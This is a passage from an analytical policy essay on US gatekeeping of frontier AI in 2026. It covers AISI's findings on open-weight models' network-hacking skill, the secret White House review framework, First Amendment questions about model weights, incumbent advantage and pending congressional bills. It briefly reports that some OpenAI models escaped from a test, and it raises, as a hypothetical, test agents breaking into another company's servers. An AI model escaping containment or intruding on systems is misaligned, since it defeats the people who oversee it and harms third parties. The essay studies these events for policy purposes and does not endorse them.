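| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | New simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

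Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI trusts the network results less than those from the short tasks, because it has few simulated networks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

The open models were cheaper too. At list prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

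The K3.1 Pro result matters most because the US government had restricted Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small new network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these differences are too small to rank one model above the other. Each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could complete the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had completed, and none of the networks had human defenders.

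AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the skill available to everyone has risen. The danger can therefore grow even when the gap in months stays steady. The gap can also look larger than it is. In July, K3 scored less than half the American average on ExploitBench, and an official might have inferred that the lead was comfortable. Less than four months later, anyone could download a model as good at hacking networks as Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it.

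The length of the lead may depend partly on how easily rivals can train on the leading companies' models. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, that is, by training K3 on Fable's answers. Fable had been on public sale for only about 18 days in total when K3 appeared, so distillation can hardly account for the whole model, though it could have improved the last stages of training. Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. If followers keep up largely by distillation, checking who customers are would lengthen the lead, and companies can do that without any government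 licence.

### Two conclusions from the same fact

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a developer can't recall published weights. Stout concludes that gatekeeping fails because weights cost almost nothing to copy and the people who want to misuse them can get them from another country. He cites a study that found a 2007 American rule on exports to China reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but also led Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in those fields. He argues that such controls can at best cause a delay.

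Stout wants AI companies to secure their own test environments and watch their interfaces for abuse, since they can see suspicious accounts and payments long before a regulator can. He also wants open-weight models to be used for defence. A $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, but a free model running locally could check emails for fraud or read security logs. This is close to Howard's 2023 programme.

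Supporters of a prior check draw the opposite conclusion. A company that sells access to a model through an interface can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous, which limits the harm to what has already happened. Once the company has published the weights, the danger lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Inspection before release is therefore most useful for open-weight models, and punishment afterwards is least useful. AISI describes the risk from publishing highly capable hacking models as "persistent and irreversible", though it recommends a mixture of safeguards rather than a licence. A British parliamentary committee has since called for safeguards on irreversible releases.

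A check on weights would also cost less than a check on every release, because the developer can sell access while the testers work. Moonshot left eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk. Customers who need to run the model privately or alter it have to wait, but everyone else can use it in the meantime. A legislature could require an interval of, say, 30 days for models above some level of skill. This would be a published rule if the developer could release the weights on day 31 regardless of what the testers found, but a permission regime if officials could extend the wait.

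A check prevents harm only if it binds whoever would publish first. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the two Kimi models all come from Chinese companies, so an American check on American weights would not have delayed any of them. China's government, which already reviews public chatbots before launch, was best placed to hold K3 back. The argument from irreversibility is sound, but in late 2026 it supports an agreement between the United States and China more strongly than a licence in either country alone.

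### What are four months worth?

The two sides also disagree about the value of delay. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get the same skill without safeguards. How much that is worth depends on how fast they work. Suppose defenders get a closed model on day one and repair a fixed share r of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an equally good open-weight model after T months, the share of flaws still open to them is:

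(1 − r)^T

The repair rates in this table are invented.

| Flaws repaired each month | Still open after 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 81 per cent | 70 per cent |

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model's weights after one month, and a Chinese company will publish the weights of an equally capable model after four. If an American review delays the first release by three months, the share of flaws still open falls from 80 to 41 per cent if defenders are quick, but only from 95 to 81 per cent if they are slow. A year-long review would achieve no more, because the Chinese weights would still arrive in the fourth month. A review would also make no difference if no American company planned to publish before the Chinese one.

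People who think gatekeeping is futile are therefore assuming that repairs will be slow, that a foreign developer is close behind, or both. Supporters of a check assume that defenders will use the time it gives them and that no rival will shorten it. The evidence suggests that repairs are slow, since software makers had fixed hardly any of the flaws Mythos found by the time Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also allows 135 days before publishing a flaw, which is longer than four months, so an equally good open-weight model could arrive while a flaw reported on the first day is still unrepaired.

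AISI's figures cover only hacking. Laboratories can screen orders for DNA, but nobody can fix a population's vulnerability to a new disease in a few months, so a short delay would probably give less protection against biological weapons than against hacking. But a single successful biological attack could do far more harm, so even a small reduction in risk is worth more.

Delaying the release of a closed model can shorten the time defenders have to prepare before rivals catch up. If rivals needed four to seven months to match GPT-5.6 whatever OpenAI did, the 13-day delay took away between 6 and 11 per cent of that time for defenders outside the 20 or so chosen organisations. They lost less if rivals were training their models on GPT-5.6's answers, because the delay would then have held up the rivals too.

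### Encryption as a weapon

A government that wants to require consent before publication faces legal as well as practical problems. In the United States, the legal problems arose long before AI. In the 1990s, American export law treated encryption software much like weapons. The Arms Export Control Act let the president list defence goods that nobody could export without a licence, and the list included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy" of information.

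The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper. He sued, arguing that the licensing rules prevented him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it in journals and online discussions. He considered this a prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech, because the First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech.

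A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that his code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him, largely because the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The ruling concerned source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and did not extend protection to object code, the version that a machine runs.

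The case never settled whether software is speech. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, the government loosened its encryption rules in 2000, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Other appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), have accepted that source code can express ideas, while allowing the government to regulate what the code does.

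### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected, since engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them with each other. They think the weights are probably not protected, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and because the weights are instructions to a machine, like object code.

Mark and Scher acknowledge the obvious objection that a language model's function is to produce language. A building inspector can regulate the structure in a skyscraper's plans without judging the architect's taste, but it is much harder to separate a model's function from its expression. Readers have rights too. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Mark and Scher cite, points out that the Supreme Court has protected speech by foreign propagandists because of its value to American listeners. If courts treated a model's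 answers the same way, a ban on downloading K3 could violate the rights of American users even though Moonshot has none to assert.

### Would a licence survive in court?

If the courts did treat publishing weights as speech, the outcome would depend on the kind of restraint. To forbid a particular publication, the government must meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 and show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It has rarely succeeded. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. An order against publishing weights would likewise become pointless once a single copy was online.

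Courts judge a licensing scheme more leniently, because it lets some applicants publish. Mark and Scher list four safeguards it needs:

- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher conclude that a well-designed licence for releasing models would probably stand up in court, because safety tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, such as making a weapon, not to suppress opinions. Courts have allowed the government to control software for simulating nuclear reactors and for making untraceable guns on similar grounds. Mark and Scher also rely on a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. A court might therefore accept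 a restriction based on a future risk.

The licensing schemes that Mark and Scher take as models, for aircraft, medicines and reactors, make the company prove that its product is safe, but the fourth safeguard makes the government prove that a refusal is justified. A licence could avoid this conflict if courts considered it content-neutral, because the safeguards would then be unnecessary and the government would need to show only an important interest. But Mark and Scher accept that tests for dangerous biological instructions probably depend on content. For those tests, the government would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is no broader than necessary. It could meet that standard for instructions that help people make biological weapons, but this would be much harder for a licence that also covers bias or misinformation, as *Certified Safe* proposed.

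The rulings in Bernstein's favour support the case against licensing, as does Castro's comparison of releasing a model to publishing. The comparison is strongest for weights, because putting a file online for anyone to read or copy looks more like publishing a book than selling a service does. But courts since the 1990s have usually upheld rules about what software does. Mark and Scher's 2025 prediction seems more likely than not to be right for a narrow statute with published criteria and a short deadline, though no court has yet ruled on such a law.

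The methods that officials used in 2026 would probably fare worse under Bernstein's case. The letter that restricted Fable had no published standard, and the classified benchmark in the June order could hardly serve as one if it became the test for a licence. Export law also has a gap where release is irreversible, because freely published software generally falls outside it, as Stout notes. Anthropic could switch its model off within hours, but the power that the Commerce Department used against it might not reach an American company that had put its weights on the internet. If that power did not apply, developers that wanted to avoid such a letter would have a reason to publish their weights.

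## August and September 2026: the unpublished framework and whether gatekeeping favours incumbents

The June order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to work out how companies would hand over new models for review. They finished the framework on time and described it to selected companies, but did not publish it. Smaller developers complained that only their largest competitors knew the terms. Their complaint was a version of an old argument against licensing, that it protects established firms from newcomers.

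### A framework that companies had to memorise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, so many people outside the government had expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

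On 4 August White House staff went through the finished text with the companies they had invited. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to work largely from memory. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers generally had no part in these talks.

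People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks", and one source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. The government would keep them in high-security environments, log who uses them, and have officials from several parts of the administration review them.

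The phrase "national security risks" could cover more than hacking, the only skill the June order's benchmark measures. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most. A voluntary scheme would have done little about the Chinese models that worried officials most. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that this "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

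Secrecy may also reduce the number of models the government sees. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

### Demands for the text

Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, asked four federal agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the participants' names. The agencies produced nothing, and the group sued in early September. It argued in its complaint that the records would be useful only for weeks, because new frontier models were already going through the review.

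On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump, according to Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*. The letter came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The other signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, to the consumer group Public Citizen. R Street and the Center for American Progress, which usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, both signed.

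The signatories asked the White House to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and to develop it openly from then on. They also wanted members of Congress to have full access to it while working on AI legislation. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages for national security or confidentiality.

Part of their case was that a framework known only to the largest companies could influence the structure of the market, entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, states the advantage to incumbents as a fact in its headline. In the autumn, David Sacks made the same charge of regulatory capture against a plan from Anthropic's chief executive.

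The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats in Congress pressed for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later Adam Conner, who had called the American system de facto licensing, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). By then the press had partial answers to the first two questions but none to the third, which matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute that test American models before release.

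In August, De Mooy (2026) proposed a wider test in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. Under this test, a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the process.

| De Mooy's question | What outsiders knew by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A definition leaked to the press, with its main terms undefined |
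| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days; nothing about an extension or a missed deadline |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | No published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No published appeal |
| What will the public be told, and when? | No published commitment |

De Mooy thinks that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, and that the government could answer these questions without revealing its tests. Export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. De Mooy also wants companies to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop them. That default would make the review a notice period rather than a permission requirement.

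A Semafor columnist took the milder view that officials were not hiding much because they had not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. That fits what participants said about the vague definitions. But a company that did not take part can't plan around the rules, whether they are secret or unfinished.

### What a $5 million review costs

Howard warned in 2023 that licensing would concentrate power in society as a whole. A narrower claim, which is easier to test, is that gatekeeping gives established firms an advantage over firms trying to catch up or enter the market. Gatekeeping could do this through fixed compliance costs, influence over the rules, or a head start for customers who get a model early.

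Compliance costs are fixed when small and large firms pay about the same amount, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million in staff time, security and legal advice. That is 25 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that earns $20 million, but 0.025 per cent for one that earns $20 billion.

A delay works differently, because a larger firm loses more sales each day. If all of a firm's revenue depends on the new model, a 30-day wait costs it 30/365 of a year's revenue, or 8.2 per cent, whatever its size. An established firm can usually keep selling its older models while it waits, so the last column of the table assumes that only a fifth of its revenue depends on the new one. All the figures are invented.

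| | Small firm, all revenue at stake | Large firm, all revenue at stake | Large firm, a fifth at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Review | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Sales lost in 30 days | $1.6 million | $1.64 billion | $329 million |
| Total | $6.6 million | $1.65 billion | $334 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 33% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

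The small firm is still worse off, but by a factor of 4 or 20 instead of 1,000. Almost all of the large firm's cost comes from delay, which helps explain why the leading companies argued in May about the length of the review. Cutting it from 90 days to 30 would save the firm in the last column about $660 million, far more than it could save on lawyers. Tech Jack Solutions names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that reportedly wanted 14 days.

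A month's delay may also lose a developer more than a twelfth of a year's sales, because a model does not stay new for a year. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. If a model would lead the market for 90 days and competitors keep releasing theirs, a 30-day delay uses up a third of that time.

A small firm could also run out of money, whereas the large firm could borrow. Suppose the small firm has $15 million in the bank and spends $3 million a month. Paying for the review and waiting a month without sales would use $8 million, more than half its cash.

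Delay could become more harmful to large developers too if the reported limits on employees' access to a model under review apply to the developer's own staff, as Nolan (2026) interprets them in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A company whose researchers could not use their best model for 30 days would also lose time on the next one.

### Would a small developer have to pay?

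The small firm in the table probably could not afford to train a frontier model. A newcomer that raises $500 million from investors to train one could pay for a $5 million review with 1 per cent of it. Training costs had limited the frontier to a few companies before any government asked to see a model, so a review that applies only at the frontier can't have caused that concentration and would add little to it.

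Lawmakers can also exempt smaller firms, as California did with its revenue threshold. The unpublished framework seems to have a similar effect, since sources told Axios that it would probably leave out companies with less advanced systems. Some observers told Nolan that leaving out open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles than the leaders.

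But an exemption is worth more when a company can tell that it qualifies. A start-up can easily check its revenue against California's $500 million threshold, but the framework's definition is secret, so a start-up planning a launch has to guess whether officials will call. After what happened to Fable, its investors may wonder too. The framework therefore spares most small developers a review but still leaves them with some uncertainty.

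Fixed costs are a stronger objection to regulations that apply to thousands of ordinary businesses. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, estimated that under the AI Act's proposed rules for high-risk uses, a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a company with €2 million in annual revenue, the initial cost would be about 10 to 17 per cent of that revenue. A company that already had such a system would pay much less.

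A duty to publish information can also be expensive. A Californian bill, AB 412, would require AI developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in Techdirt's *ai training* archive that nobody has a machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against. He expects the bill to lock in the power of the largest AI companies. Developers would not need permission to release a model under the bill, so if Mullin is right, a published rule can protect incumbents without gatekeeping.

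### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measurements of this effect come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data but does not require them to get a licence first.

For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the law took effect. Within a week, websites cut the number of suppliers they used for visitors from the EU by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

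Economists commonly measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A 17 per cent increase would take it to 4,446, for example if the shares became 58, 31 and 11 per cent, with the smallest firm losing almost half its share.

By the end of 2018, the overall number of suppliers and level of concentration had returned to about where they started, though not among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and a website that fears a fine may feel safer with Google than with a company it barely knows, so the result doesn't show that small suppliers failed because they couldn't afford to comply. Customers could favour well-known AI developers for the same reason.

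The law seems to have done more lasting damage to the supply of new apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Because the law affected apps almost everywhere at once, the researchers had to rely heavily on comparing one period with another, so other changes in the app market may explain part of the fall.

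These studies support the claim that fixed costs hurt small firms. But an app developer may be one person with a laptop, while a frontier developer has a data centre and hundreds of employees, and the GDPR offers small firms few exemptions. The figures are therefore a better guide to what would happen if a legislature put duties on everyone who modifies or uses a model, as the Texas bill of 2025 nearly did. There is little evidence from AI itself, because California's frontier law took effect only in January 2026 and too few companies train frontier models to measure a change in their number with much confidence.

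### Who gets to write the rules

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of how firms can use regulation against competitors. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake are more likely to pay for years of lobbying than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. In Stigler's account, control over who may enter an industry is one of the most valuable things a government can give it.

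Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to road transport. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so competed less with lorries. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. A heavy load damages a road equally in either case, but only lorries that served two or more stations could take the railway's business.

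He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start up since 1938. This is almost exactly what critics of permission regimes fear. But in 1978 Congress opened the industry to newcomers, against the wishes of most established airlines. Stigler's theory accounts less well for this kind of loss than for how firms win protection in the first place.

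Licences for workers provide more recent evidence. In a 2019 paper, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared the two sides of state borders where only one state required a licence for an occupation. They estimated that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. Some of the people kept out might have done the job badly. Mark Anderson and three colleagues found that the licensing of American midwives between 1900 and 1940 reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. A licence can protect both existing practitioners and the public, so evidence of reduced entry doesn't settle whether it is worth having.

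Members of a profession often control the board that licenses it. In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the dental board had to be practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board could not claim a state's immunity from competition law, because no state official actively supervised it.

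The AI companies had much less power than the dentists, since officials wrote the framework and could ignore the companies' comments. But the companies had access that competitors lacked. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed the draft in late July. They then sent back proposed edits, which nobody has published, so outsiders can't tell whether any were meant to slow a competitor down.

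The leaked terms are an odd result if the leaders wanted to handicap their rivals. The review applies to advanced closed models, the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell, and exempts open-weight models and probably less advanced ones. It lasts 30 days, more than twice the 14 that some companies had wanted. Nvidia may have come closer to getting what it wanted. It sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and its staff attended the August meetings. A week earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues for open-source AI, had met Trump and Lutnick, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Huang won the exemption. If he did, a very large company used its influence to spare smaller developers from a rule, which the usual theory of regulatory capture doesn't predict.

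The policies that large AI companies have supported don't follow a simple pattern either. Altman favoured licensing in 2023. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The proposal stresses what the federal government can do that no company can, such as draw on classified intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the June order, partly because, according to Lawfare, nobody had yet written the framework's terms.

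Other large companies have supported looser rules. Meta, Microsoft and Perault's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, which also covers Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. A capture theory that counts both support for rules and opposition to them as evidence of self-interest can't be proved wrong, so it doesn't help much. It can be tested only on particular terms, such as who is exempt and how long a review takes. On those terms, the companies that commented on the draft seem to have ended up with a burden that many of their competitors avoid.

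### Customers who get the model first

The third advantage goes to customers that officials or companies choose for early access, because they can use a model while their competitors wait. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had such access in early August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability, and points out that researchers, small firms and civil society groups lack the standing to negotiate access.

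A hypothetical example shows how a short head start can have much longer-lasting effects. Two security companies normally split $12 million of new one-year contracts equally each month. One gets a model that finds flaws the other's tools miss, and during a 30-day head start it signs $9 million of contracts instead of $6 million, leaving its competitor with $3 million. The competitor then gets the model too, but it has to wait a year before it can bid for those customers again.

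The organisations chosen first, such as the named partners in Project Glasswing, have mostly been large. This is reasonable because a flaw in Windows or in a major bank's systems can hurt millions of people. A bank that uses the model to repair its own network does not take unfair advantage of anyone, but a security company can use it to win new customers as well as to protect existing ones. Restricting partners to using the model on their own systems would remove much of this commercial advantage, but it would also stop security companies from using it to protect hospitals and small businesses that have no security experts.

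Anthropic chose its first partners without a government list, so companies can create this advantage by themselves. But when each developer chooses separately, an organisation that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. If officials help every developer choose, an organisation rejected by one may be rejected by all. The government's feedback on OpenAI's first partners for GPT-5.6 was a step in that direction.

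Secret selection also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress article describes a hypothetical administration that admits the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. In Conner's other example, a president holds back one company's model but approves a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. Published criteria would give those excluded a standard to cite when they object, though such abuse would still be possible.

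Developers could gain a related advantage if customers came to prefer models that the government had reviewed. De Mooy suggests that being able to advertise a completed review could be a legitimate incentive to take part. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared that customers might move to "government-approved" closed models. Developers of open-weight models don't know whether they could submit them for review. The websites that kept their biggest suppliers after the GDPR give this fear some support, but nobody has yet shown that businesses choose an AI model because officials have tested it.

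### Which mechanism has the best support?

The argument that fixed costs favour incumbents has the best research behind it, but most of that research concerns published rules that bind very small firms. It is a good reason to exempt those firms, but it gives little support for preferring rules to permission. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a review, and the main risk it faces from one is delay.

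The evidence that incumbents influence the rules is strong in other industries but mixed in this case. Only the largest companies saw the draft, but the leaked terms put the burden mainly on them. Protect Democracy's lawsuit might reveal the edits to the draft, which could change this assessment in either direction.

The head start is the best-supported objection to the American system of 2026. It doesn't depend on a small firm's budget or on anyone's motives, because an organisation on the list has the model and its competitor doesn't. No study has measured how much business has changed hands as a result, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The incumbents who benefit also differ from those in the usual complaint. They are established banks, software makers and security companies, which gain an advantage over their smaller competitors whichever laboratory built the model.

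Officials could remedy this by publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and letting rejected organisations apply again. Neither step would reveal anything about how the National Security Agency tests a model's ability to hack.

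## September to December 2026: bills to license, test or block models

Congress could settle by statute the questions the White House had left to an unpublished framework, including whether officials may stop a release. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier models, but none had passed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would let officials block dangerous models.

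### Two attempts in the Senate

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models for 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the June order. Access alone would not have let officials stop a release, so a developer could have released its model after the 45 days whatever the tests found. An accord signed about the same time was voluntary for companies, as the June order was.

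Cruz was also negotiating a stronger bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about the draft in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

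The duty of care is a rule, since a developer can release its model and defend its precautions later. The effect of a power to block depends heavily on who has to go to court. The Senate draft would let the government stop a release and leave the company to persuade a judge to allow it, whereas under California's SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge before a release stopped. Anthropic waited 177 days for its ruling against the Pentagon, so a right to sue may do little for a company whose model stays off the market during the case.

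The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz said his focus was catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those risks, officials could not use it against a model like Fable, whose hacking skills alarmed them.

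In July, members of the House had proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test.

### Three bills compared

FRONTIER is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, launched it in July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she is still talking to Obernolte, but that he has not formally joined the new version.

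Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day. Schiff (2026) had argued in a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that the law should require every AI company to accept independent monitors.

The entries marked "July" come from the first version of FRONTIER, which the revision may have changed.

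| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Advanced models | Frontier models | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations (July) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides | The government, which must approve a model before release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
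| By what standard | Evaluations organised by a new regulator | Safety standards set by the government | No binding safety standard; an order needs an imminent catastrophic risk (July) |
| How long | Until the government approves | Testing comes before any use, inside the company or outside | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable (July) |
| What appeal | At least a suit under general administrative law | The sponsors promise "due process" | A fast hearing, then federal court (July) |

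All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have replaced state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Obernolte's office quoted Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, praising the bill's "clear, uniform" standards. Without a provision replacing state duties, a developer could satisfy federal officials and still breach state law.

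Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The comparison is fair on the need for consent. But a statute would give officials clear authority to refuse, which they lacked when they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and would give a refused developer a formal decision to challenge.

SAFE is harder to classify. Government evaluators would test a model before the company put it to use, and the model would have to meet government standards. SAFE would be a rule with a power to stop if the company could release the model after a fixed testing period unless the Secretary objected. It would be a permission regime if the company had to wait for the evaluators to announce that they had finished, because they could then hold the model back without ever refusing it.

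SAFE would also regulate development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would apply even to a company that never sold the resulting models, whereas a licence required only for release would not.

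The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For example, Hugging Face might be able to sue if another company's test agents broke into its servers. This would fill a gap in use-based law, though the damages a victim could collect would still be limited by what the developer can pay.

### What an emergency order would take

The July text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

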